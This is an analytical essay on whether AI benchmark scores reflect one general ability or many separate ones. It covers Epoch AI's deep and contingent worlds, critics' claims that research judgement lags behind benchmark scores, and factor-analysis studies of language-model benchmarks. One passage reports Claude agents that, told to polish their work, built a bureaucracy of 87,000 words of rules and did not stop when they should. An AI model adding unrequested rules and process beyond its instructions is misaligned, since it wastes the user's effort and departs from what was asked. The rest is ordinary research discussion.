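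If mathematics, programming and translation were completely separate abilities, and developers doubled their spending on all three every year, each new model would beat the previous one at all three. The scores would correlate as strongly as if one ability were responsible, but the cause would be the developers' growing budgets. Epoch's finding that one dimension summarises much of the variation in scores is therefore consistent with either a single ability or several separate ones.

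AI has resembled both the contingent world and the deep world at different times. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else, as we would expect in the contingent world. Early language models looked more like the deep world, because text prediction alone let them beat specialised programs at one language task after another.

The two worlds should differ most in the abilities that developers have not spent money on. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic concentrated on many-step programming tasks, and that its Claude models of the time were unexceptional at advanced mathematics. If one ability were behind both, the models' mathematics should have improved along with their programming. Epoch treats this as only weak evidence for the contingent world, and sees a stronger sign in how much developers spend on specialised training material, such as practice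 tasks for particular industries. That spending isn't decisive either, because practice tasks bought for one industry might also improve performance in many others.

AI could still reach human level in the contingent world. Developers have plenty of money and a type of model that can learn from almost any data, so they can keep raising every score as long as they can get suitable data and enough computing power. Epoch doubts that anything rules this out in principle. But improving one ability would do little to improve the others: "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." If investment stopped, so would progress on all of them.

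In the deep world, a forecaster can expect a model that keeps improving to acquire, sooner or later, abilities that nobody thought to train. In the contingent world, an ability can stay far behind because developers haven't noticed that it is missing, see no market for it or can't collect the data to teach it. Some critics think scientific research needs abilities that could lag in this way. There are also many possibilities between these extremes. For example, training on legal work might help a good deal with accounting but hardly at all with biology, and a general score would then predict some new abilities well and others badly.

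### Larger than a person

The best-known reply to the philosophers is a joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on April Fools' Day. It gives seven mock proofs that no machine could be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or some complicated formula, and any future machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others.

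The joke's argument parallels the argument about weights almost step by step. But a lorry is taller, wider and heavier than any person, so people can call it larger without first agreeing on a formula for size. Likewise, the system in the invented example that scored 95, 85 and 80 won under all weights. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with chimpanzees, the joke counts against the view that having many dimensions protects people from being surpassed.

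Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid that exact mistake. They think people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture, and they cite limits in training data and AI's difficulty with everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity. Their prediction about technology may turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't depend on the point about weights, and the size analogy doesn't refute it.

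The analogy is also little help in predicting when AI will reach human level. Garfinkel and colleagues mention in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed people in one narrow dimension. If an engineer made a lamp post a metre taller every year, we couldn't use its height to predict when it would be wider than a person, because widening it is a separate job. Blowing air into a balloon, by contrast, makes it taller and wider at once. To extend one trend line to human level, a forecaster has to assume that AI grows like the balloon. Whether it does is the same question as the earlier one about deep and contingent worlds.

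Another difference is that anyone with a tape measure and scales can check whether a machine is larger than a person, but nobody has a complete list of human abilities to check. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a blog post that defends the analogy with size, avoids this problem by defining AGI as the point when people can no longer identify ways AI is less capable than humans. The post compares this to a growing child becoming smarter than a chimpanzee, which happens at some point even though no one can say exactly when. But under this definition, the date of AGI depends partly on how hard people look for weaknesses. One reader replies that however skilled AI becomes, it will still do some things that look incredibly dumb, and that it may learn to avoid tasks it is bad at, as people do.

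The author also admits that humans don't beat chimpanzees at everything, and says the danger lies in AI gaining the human power to reshape the world. That may well be right, but it also means that AI could become extremely powerful before it matches every human ability, so predicting when AI will be that powerful is different from predicting when it will match every human ability.

The longer the unevenness lasts, the more it matters to a forecast. *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, a forum post, objects to charts that put humans and AI on one axis. One reader replies that AI will probably go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, a single line would be a tolerable summary, because AI would pass people at nearly all abilities within a few years.

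In the post's main example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. OpenAI released o3 the next day, and a reader reported that it succeeded at the same task. OpenAI could hardly have trained o3 to fix that failure overnight, which is slight evidence against the idea that developers simply patch each failure that people publicise.

### An uneven profile in November 2026

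By late 2026, the remaining gaps were harder to describe than errors such as miscounting words. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, which leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. He concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, and calls it jagged because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

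Mollick chose varied tasks. He asked the model to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. Although he knew of no public instructions for this, the model worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games that ran on the first try. When he asked it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the business launched, so the result is evidence that the model can plan a business, but it doesn't show whether the model can run one.

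The weaknesses appeared when Mollick asked for a website based on a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major factual errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model also explained the rhythm and word choice of poems very confidently, without using what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

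A Chinese news report, 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), describes another of Mollick's experiments. A team of AI agents under Fable 5.2 had built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, and Mollick told them to stop adding new ones and polish what they had. Days later he found that they had set up a bureaucracy to do the polishing, with 87,000 words of rules. 新智元 concludes that the model can finish a very complex task but doesn't stop when it should.

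These are one user's impressions of tasks he picked himself, and no human expert did the same tasks for comparison. Mollick also admits that he can't always tell whether a lapse of taste came from the model or from his own vague instructions. Still, his account shows that whether a model counts as human level depends heavily on the definition. Fable 5.2 nearly meets his standard, which is human-level performance on most tasks, but not the blog post's, which is that people can find no remaining weaknesses.

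The gaps Mollick found are mostly in taste and judgement. Reinforcement learning is less suited to improving these because a computer can't easily check them. We would expect such gaps on the contingent view. Someone who believes in one general ability can reply that taste is harder than programming and that models will acquire it later on the same trend. The two views make different predictions about a model that keeps improving at programming and mathematics while its developer does nothing to train its taste, because only the deep view implies that its taste should improve anyway.

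## The case that research needs abilities the trends do not measure

Several critics object to the last step of the forecasting argument, that a model that reaches human level on the scale can also do research. They think that the benchmarks behind the trend lines and the training behind the rising scores both leave out research judgement, the ability to tell which questions, ideas and results are worth pursuing. A model with poor taste can still build a working website, but poor judgement does more damage in research, because someone has to decide what is worth studying before anyone can study it well.

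### Why research is hard to score

An AI agent, meaning a model that takes many steps on its own towards a goal, can improve a program by trial and error if it learns after each attempt whether the program got better. The MIT memo *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) gives the example of AutoResearch, a system in which an agent edits a single file of code that trains a small language model. Each training run lasts at most five minutes and produces one number, which measures how well the small model predicts text it has not seen. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which edits will help, because it can try many and keep the ones that improve the number.

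Abdelmoneum and colleagues think that many recent successes of AI agents depended on three conditions that AutoResearch meets: a narrow domain, quick results and an automatic score. All three are weaker in academic research. Researchers can take a project in any direction, and the field may ignore an important paper for years. A computer can often check a single step, such as a calculation, but it can't yet calculate a score soon after a project ends that reliably captures whether the work is new, correct and valuable in the long run.

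In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply the same argument to AI research. Two of them, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are computer scientists known for the view that AI is a "normal technology". The group writes that agents can't "hill-climb" their way into choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, or recognising that an approach has failed. Hill-climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score.

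Suppose a team wants to know whether a new diet is good for people. The team first has to choose what to measure, such as heart attacks rather than weight after three months, and judge how many years is long enough. It can't use a score to make these two decisions, because there is no score until it has made them. Once the team has decided to count heart attacks over ten years, anyone can use that count to compare two diets. If half the participants give up the diet in the first year, the team also has to decide whether to redesign the study or drop the question.

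In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve any solvable task that is easy to verify. In the ideal task, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and a computer can check many solutions at once, within seconds and with little error, and rank them by quality. Wei says virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet these conditions, except the ranking.

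If the same properties make a task easy to train on and easy to turn into a benchmark, benchmarks will mostly contain the tasks on which AI improves fastest. An index such as the ECI combines only existing benchmarks, so it may measure progress well on verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked automatically or with little effort, but be a poor measure of progress on other tasks.

Peer review scores research, but the scores are noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted ones.

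Slow and noisy feedback doesn't make training impossible, since human researchers learn judgement from it. Wei points out that people can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing tests that a program has to pass. Kirgis and colleagues say that an AI reviewer able to judge research reliably could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning. How long AI lacks research judgement therefore depends partly on how soon someone builds a good enough substitute for expert opinion, which Abdelmoneum and colleagues call a central open problem.

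### Answering questions and asking them

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suspects that being good at answering questions can get in the way of asking them. He wrote *The Einstein AI model* in 2025 in response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had described AI compressing a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf had been a straight-A student who could predict what his examiners would ask. When he began a PhD, he was shocked to find himself a "mediocre researcher". He could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book, apart from minor variations, and he found it hard to question what he had learned.

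Wolf concludes that people are wrong to picture Einstein as a good student scaled up. Copernicus proposed that the Earth might orbit the Sun, against the accepted knowledge of his day. In Wolf's view, developers are training models to be obedient assistants, and current trends will produce "yes-men on servers" that rarely challenge anything. He points out that FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two very hard benchmarks, consist of questions whose answers the examiners already know. Similarly, he considers AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised Go experts, a brilliant answer to a problem set by the rules of Go, and thinks a breakthrough on Einstein's level would be more like inventing the game.

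One man's career is weak evidence about people in general, and even weaker evidence about AI. Part of the essay is also out of date. Wolf wrote that language models had not generated any new knowledge, and they have since solved major open problems in mathematics. But those solutions don't refute his main claim, because he expected AI to produce an outstanding proof soon and said in advance that he wouldn't count it as a paradigm shift. He suggests testing a model on a recent discovery it can't know about, to see whether it starts to generate the right questions. He admits this is difficult to arrange, because developers train most models on nearly everything people have written.

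### Solving problems and understanding them

Some leading mathematicians think that solving problems isn't the main goal even in mathematics, where missing scores should matter least because a computer can check a proof. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

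The medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. But they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They write that a solution to a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. If AI solves problems without providing such insights, the number of solved problems no longer shows how much anyone understands.

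This supports the view that problem-solving and understanding need separate measures. The medallists are mainly warning about harm to students, to the sharing of ideas and to the crediting of earlier work, not predicting that AI will never understand mathematics. Participants at a Stanford symposium in spring 2026 made a more direct claim about ability. According to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026), they roughly agreed that defining the right concepts, understanding why a proof works and deciding which questions matter remained human work.

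Other mathematicians dispute the word "proxy". Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, says that some mathematicians, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. For them, a benchmark of unsolved problems measures much of what they care about. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds that what counts as understanding has changed over time, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. M. Levent Doğan, in the second response, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but asks why anyone should assume AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and never manage the rest.

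Gowers's group in Cambridge tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. Language models learned to prove them without the group's insights. AI may therefore be able to do a task without an ability that people rely on for it, and research judgement could be one such ability.

### Three claims of different strength

Critics draw conclusions of very different strength from these arguments. The weak claim is that we can't tell from current trends when AI will be able to do research. The medium claim is that research ability will lag behind benchmark scores for years. The strong claim is that the current approach of training ever more capable language models may never produce that ability.

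The weak claim needs only two premises: benchmarks don't measure research judgement, and nobody has established that this judgement improves in step with the abilities they do measure. Kirgis and colleagues support the claim by saying that evidence on agents and open-ended questions is limited. Someone who accepts the weak claim can still expect AI to do excellent research next year. A forecaster could answer the claim by showing that, among models released at about the same time, those with higher general scores also do better open-ended research.

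The medium claim also requires that good feedback on research stay scarce for years, and that training on verifiable tasks do little for judgement in the meantime. The second condition would hold in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where developers have to pay to develop each ability separately, but not in its "deep" world. Kapoor and Narayanan probably come closest to the medium claim. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They don't say how many years a lag would last, and their experiment, in which human experts rejected two papers written by agents, measured ability only in mid-2026.

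Wolf and the MIT group don't go as far as the medium claim. Wolf expects no scientific revolutions from AI "until we find a way to incentivize" models to question what they know, and we could find one at any time. Abdelmoneum and colleagues write that their system isn't meant to come up with research ideas itself, though they add "yet" in a footnote.

Anyone making the strong claim has to explain why more training of the same kind can't help. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind offers an explanation in *LLMs can’t jump* (2026). He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds general rules in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, and abduction invents a hypothesis to explain something surprising. Zahavy says that large language models (LLMs) have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction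 that produces new scientific axioms.

Zahavy's example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory agreed with almost every observation. The one known exception was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. An AI model that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none left to reduce. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that, within the box, acceleration and gravity are the same thing. Zahavy thinks this kind of reasoning depends on simulating physical experience. He suggests that world models, AI systems that simulate an environment that an agent can act in, might be capable of it, so his claim is about language models, not all AI.

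Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, doubt that physical simulation is necessary. Their example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in discrete units. They say he did so because classical physics implied that a hot object gives off infinite energy, a contradiction within the mathematics. They argue that abduction requires a system for which errors have a physical cost, and that a language model with fixed weights is not such a system "regardless of model scale". But Planck was trying to derive a formula that fitted new measurements of the radiation from hot objects, and physicists recognised the infinite-energy result as a problem only later. So he did have errors to correct, which makes him a weaker example than Einstein. Also, a model's weights are fixed only while it is answering, and errors do change them during training.

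Zahavy's own example is open to challenge too. Balani and Panda cite a reply that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from quantum field theory. Feynman already knew the equations he was looking for, but his derivation shows that Einstein's route wasn't the only one. Zahavy also accepts that an AI model might notice the conflict between Newton's physics and the theory of electromagnetism, which could have prompted a search without any prediction error, but he doubts that the model could then choose the right axioms.

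A more philosophical version of the strong claim is that language models only appear to reason abductively. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) attributes this appearance to patterns of human reasoning that the models absorbed from text. Even if that is correct, it matters to a forecaster only if imitated reasoning leads to worse hypotheses. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, because laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by an AI system called Co-Scientist. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), several models gave up a default answer when the constraints of a problem ruled it out, but the experimenters supplied those constraints, whereas Einstein had to find his own.

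### Most scientists are not Einstein

These critics may be asking more of AI than of people. If AI has to match Copernicus or Einstein to reach human level, almost no human has reached that level. Most human experts rarely ask original questions, and Wolf says that he couldn't, despite his training. He counts only one or two paradigm shifts a year across all of science.

One reply is that ordinary research needs judgement too. Kirgis and colleagues asked AI agents for a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, a standard that thousands of researchers meet every year. Even a paper that doesn't change its field requires its authors to choose suitable data, judge whether the results answer the question and abandon an approach that isn't working. Doctoral students learn to do these things. A lack of unusual ideas wasn't the main problem in that experiment either, since the agents' first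 hypotheses resembled those of the human authors.

The right standard also depends on what someone is forecasting. Amodei was writing about a century of discoveries, and Wolf argues that rare paradigm shifts account for most scientific progress. Anyone who predicts progress on that scale has to explain how AI will produce those shifts. Someone who predicts only that AI will do the work of a typical scientist doesn't have to explain this, because most scientists never produce one.

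Comparing AI with one typical scientist may still overstate AI's research ability, because science draws on many people with different training and interests. If each of a million scientists has one original question in a lifetime, science gets up to a million questions. A million copies of one model might keep arriving at the same few, unless their users gave them different material.

The objection does succeed against anyone who uses general relativity to argue that AI will stay below human level. An AI model that could never have invented the theory would share that limitation with nearly every physicist. It could still choose good experiments and drop bad ideas as well as they do. The weak and medium claims are about when AI will be able to do that.

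## What correlated benchmark scores show

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, and people who expect AI's research ability to rise along with its other abilities often cite this pattern. Several groups have studied it with factor analysis, treating AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. Nearly all of them find that all the benchmark scores correlate positively (a "positive manifold"), and most find one large general factor. They disagree about how many smaller factors accompany it, and they can't determine what causes the general factor from the correlations alone.

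### Two early studies

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests. Krakauer reports that their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, more than is usual for people. Ilić and Gignac interpreted the factor as achievement because it seemed to reflect knowledge the models had acquired. They found little evidence of a separate ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

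In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded that language models have three abilities. They analysed 29 models, most of them from GPT-3's generation, on 27 tasks. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, next-word prediction for 31% and reasoning for 17%. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, tended to reason better but predict the next word worse. A single ability couldn't both rise and fall, so this counts against the simplest one-ability view. But 29 models are very few for factor analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

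### Larger and newer samples

Epoch AI looked for principal components in the benchmark results behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variance. Its largest weights ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is close to a plain average of the benchmarks. The second had positive weights on tests of operating a computer and doing office work, and negative weights on tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, but the component only just exceeded what random data would produce. Epoch also estimated each model's missing scores from those of the five most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

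In a separate comparison of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics and programming were unrelated abilities, we would expect a much bigger difference between these two correlations. But Epoch warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlations between benchmarks that cover a long period.

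Krakauer reduced this problem by analysing each period separately. His four benchmarks covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. For eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component captured 92% of the variance. It captured 80% for the next seven models and 64% for the four released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models gained more in competition mathematics than in general knowledge.

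Four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. Their scores can yield at most three components, so the first would capture at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, and when every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are partly due to chance.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) covers far more models. It analyses the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 kinds of task, from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. Correlations between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64 but ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share.

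Kearns argues that this dominant factor is mainly a stand-in for model size. When he fitted a statistical model that included size and an S-shaped relation between ability and score, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But a version with the S-shaped relation and without size gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the change came from the shape of the curve. Removing the effect of size from every score lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the positive manifold.

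Kearns's three factors may not be three kinds of ability either. The first covers simple counting and parsing and appears in fairly small models. The second includes sarcasm and everyday judgements about causes and appears in larger models. The third involves keeping track of many steps and appears mostly in the largest. Kearns sees distinct abilities that emerge at different model sizes, but easy, medium and hard tasks that all drew on one ability could produce a similar pattern.

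Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, and gave the factors names such as long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Two benchmarks of the same type could belong to different factors. TriviaQA and GPQA both consist of questions with factual answers, but TriviaQA belonged to the long-document comprehension factor and GPQA to the graduate-level reasoning factor. The eight factors changed little when the researchers left out 30% of the models at random, so they don't depend on a few unusual models.

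By contrast, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, as the one-ability view would predict. But scores on one of the tests, which involves identifying the missing picture in a grid of patterns, correlated at only 0.09 with those averages. Ten models are too few to establish how weak that relation is, but the result suggests that standard benchmarks can correlate closely with one another and still miss an ability.

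### Release dates and predictions

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the most careful of these studies, tested how much of the general factor reflects release dates and whether one number is enough to predict results on a further benchmark. Zhu fixed his hypotheses and thresholds in advance and took scores on 6 July 2026 from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis. He used 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work such as professional assignments and customer service for a bank. The main sample is the 96 configurations with scores on all 12. A configuration is one model at one setting for how long it reasons.

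Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component captured 79.4% of the total variance. Zhu's rule for choosing the number of factors kept only one. He still extracted three to measure how dominant the first was, and it accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

Release date accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on this first factor. Zhu therefore predicted each benchmark score from the model's release date and subtracted the prediction, so that a model counted as strong only if it scored well for its date. When he repeated the factor analysis on what was left, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15 he had set as his threshold, so he recorded the hypothesis as failed. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points,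 so the data are compatible with no drop and with one twice as large.

The size of the drop also depended on how Zhu counted models. It was 24.1 points when he kept one entry per model instead of one for each reasoning setting. Still, a general factor with 59.6% of the common variance is much larger than either of the other factors, so release dates don't fully explain it. The adjustment may even remove too much, because newer models are better, and subtracting the effect of release date also subtracts some of that real improvement.

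For his second test, Zhu hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A single index, the average of those eleven, accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 80.8%. The improvement is small, but its interval excludes zero, and the result also holds with one entry per model. Three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better, so the improvement is not specific to paid work. Three factors predicted better than the single index with linear methods, which were the most accurate overall, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

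The 77.1% is somewhat reassuring for forecasters, because one number predicted most of the differences between models on a benchmark that wasn't used to calculate it. But the eleven benchmarks that were used always included the other three that imitate paid work. Zhu points out that hiding all four at once would be a stricter test, which he didn't run. Predicting research ability from existing benchmarks is closer to that stricter test, because few of them resemble open-ended research.

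### Why the number of factors varies

The number of factors in these studies looks like a count of abilities, but it depends heavily on the researchers' choices.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
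| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |

Kaiser's rule keeps every factor that captures more variance than one average test. That threshold is a twelfth of the total variance (8.3%) with 12 tests, but only about 2.3% with 44. A large collection of benchmarks can therefore produce more factors than a small one even if the models are the same.

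Parallel analysis is stricter. It generates random data with the same number of models and tests, and keeps only factors larger than those that chance alone produces. In a small sample, chance produces quite large factors. Zhu's second factor needed to explain as much variance as 1.57 tests, but it explained only as much as 0.91 tests. With thousands of models, chance correlations almost disappear and the threshold falls towards 1, so a real but minor factor is much more likely to pass. This is probably one reason Kearns found five factors and Zhu only one.

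The factors also depend on which tests are chosen. If someone adds four more reading tests to a set that had one, the five will correlate especially strongly with one another, and a reading factor will probably appear even though the models have not changed. Maimon and colleagues had many benchmarks that involve reading and summarising documents, and one of their eight factors covers exactly those.

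Researchers must also choose whether to let factors correlate. Maimon and colleagues assumed that theirs don't, which tends to divide whatever all the tests share among the separate factors. Zhu let his three factors correlate, and two of the three correlations between them were 0.67 and 0.72. Correlations this strong fit the hierarchy psychologists now accept for people.

Even a single rule may not clearly settle how many factors there are. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis allows up to three. The paper uses three to predict scores, although two, or more than three, sometimes predict better. Maimon and colleagues say that eight is not the uniquely correct number. The studies agree more closely that the first factor is usually much larger than the others.

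### Many small abilities that look like one

A large first factor would still not show that models have one underlying ability, because Thomson's explanation of human test scores also works for AI models, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose models have 1,000 small abilities that vary independently. Each test draws on a random 800 of them, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on those 800. Any two tests then share about 640 abilities, because about 80% of the 800 in one test also appear in the other. If each ability has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 800, and the shared abilities give two tests a covariance of about 640. Their correlation is therefore about 640 ÷ 800, or 0.8.

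With twelve such tests, the first principal component captures 1 + 11 × 0.8 = 9.8 of the 12 units of variance, or 82%. Zhu's twelve benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79 and a first component that captured 79.4% of the variance. A thousand independent abilities could therefore produce almost exactly the pattern he found.

The match holds even when tests draw on different shares of the abilities. If one test uses a random 81% of them and another a random 49%, their scores correlate at √0.81 × √0.49 = 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. Every correlation is again the product of one number for each test, which is what Spearman's one-factor theory predicts. Apart from chance variation, no analysis of the table of correlations can distinguish the two theories.

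If every test draws on 800 of the same 1,000 abilities, the sum of all 1,000 can largely be treated as a general ability for predicting results on new tests of the same type. A test that used another random 800 would correlate at about 0.89 with that sum, so a forecaster could predict its results quite well without knowing whether Spearman or Thomson was right.

The two theories give different forecasts for a task that depends on abilities no benchmark uses. Suppose research draws on 800 abilities, of which 400 are among the original 1,000 and 400 are not. It would share about 320 abilities with an ordinary test, so the correlation would be about 320 ÷ 800, or 0.4. Developers could also raise all of the original 1,000 far above human level without improving the other 400 abilities that research draws on. On Spearman's theory, by contrast, research would improve along with everything else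 as long as it depended on the general ability. The numbers are invented, since nobody knows how many abilities research draws on or how many of them existing benchmarks cover.

### What else makes scores correlate

AI models differ from human test-takers in ways that make other explanations for correlated scores more plausible. Krakauer points to three differences: models are released one after another, each built to improve on the last; they share training data; and developers work to improve their scores on known benchmarks.

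Unrelated abilities can correlate across AI models just because both improve with release date. If release date accounts for half the variance in scores on each of two tests, and the tests are otherwise unrelated, their correlation is √0.5 × √0.5, or 0.5. Zhu's average correlation was much higher, and a dominant factor remained after he adjusted for release dates. Release date therefore probably explains much of the correlation among AI models' scores, but not all of it.

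Differences in how much models learn from shared training data would produce a general factor among models of the same age. A model that learns from more of the internet, or learns more from each page, improves at law, chemistry and French together, because the internet covers all of them. This explanation requires developers to differ in the text they use or in how they use it. The factor would reflect how much a model had learned, as Ilić and Gignac's term "achievement" suggests, and would be weak evidence of ability in subjects that few people write about.

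The hardest explanation to rule out is that developers pay to improve everything at once, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. Adjusting for release date would not remove the resulting correlation, because a company with twice its rival's budget can release a model that is better at everything in the same month. Adjusting for training compute might remove some of it, but Zhu had compute figures for only 58 configurations, and adjusting for both date and compute lowered the first factor's share by only 9.3 points. Compute figures also leave out spending on specialised training material.

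### Training one ability and testing the others

Training a model on one kind of task and then testing it on others can distinguish between these explanations better than any table of correlations. The other scores should rise if there is one underlying ability and stay the same if the abilities are separate. Since 2025, several groups have run this experiment with reinforcement learning.

Some results are evidence for a shared ability. *REASONING GYM* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a group of cognitive puzzles after training only on games, even though it did poorly on the games themselves. However, part of the reward was for giving answers in the right format, so some of the gain could have come from learning how to present an answer.

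Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on 3,000 examples from one of six domains at a time and tested each version on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved after training in other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and answering questions about tables improved mainly when the model was trained on those tasks directly. The results were similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

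They suspect that Qwen had already learned a lot of mathematics, programming and science from its original training text, and that almost any reinforcement learning helped it use that knowledge. Logic puzzles were less familiar, so the model had to learn to solve them. If so, the gains in mathematics reflect what the model already knew more than the strengthening of one ability.

Gains from training can be narrow. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on a competition mathematics test and 0.5% on Zebra Puzzle, which involves working out from clues which house, owner and pet belong together. The version of Qwen that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all six domains scored 34.9% and 45.2% on the same tests. Both models started from the same base model, but the second model's training included puzzles of this kind.

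Even within mathematics, the choice of training problems affected which other scores improved. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.9 points higher on the competition test when trained on harder problems than when trained on a mixture of difficulties. It also scored 3.5 points higher on one of two tests about tables, but 9.2 points lower on an easy programming test.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems: Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion. The table gives some of their scores before and after training, in per cent.

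| Test | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after | Gemma 3 before | Gemma 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Competition programming | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Difficult science questions | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

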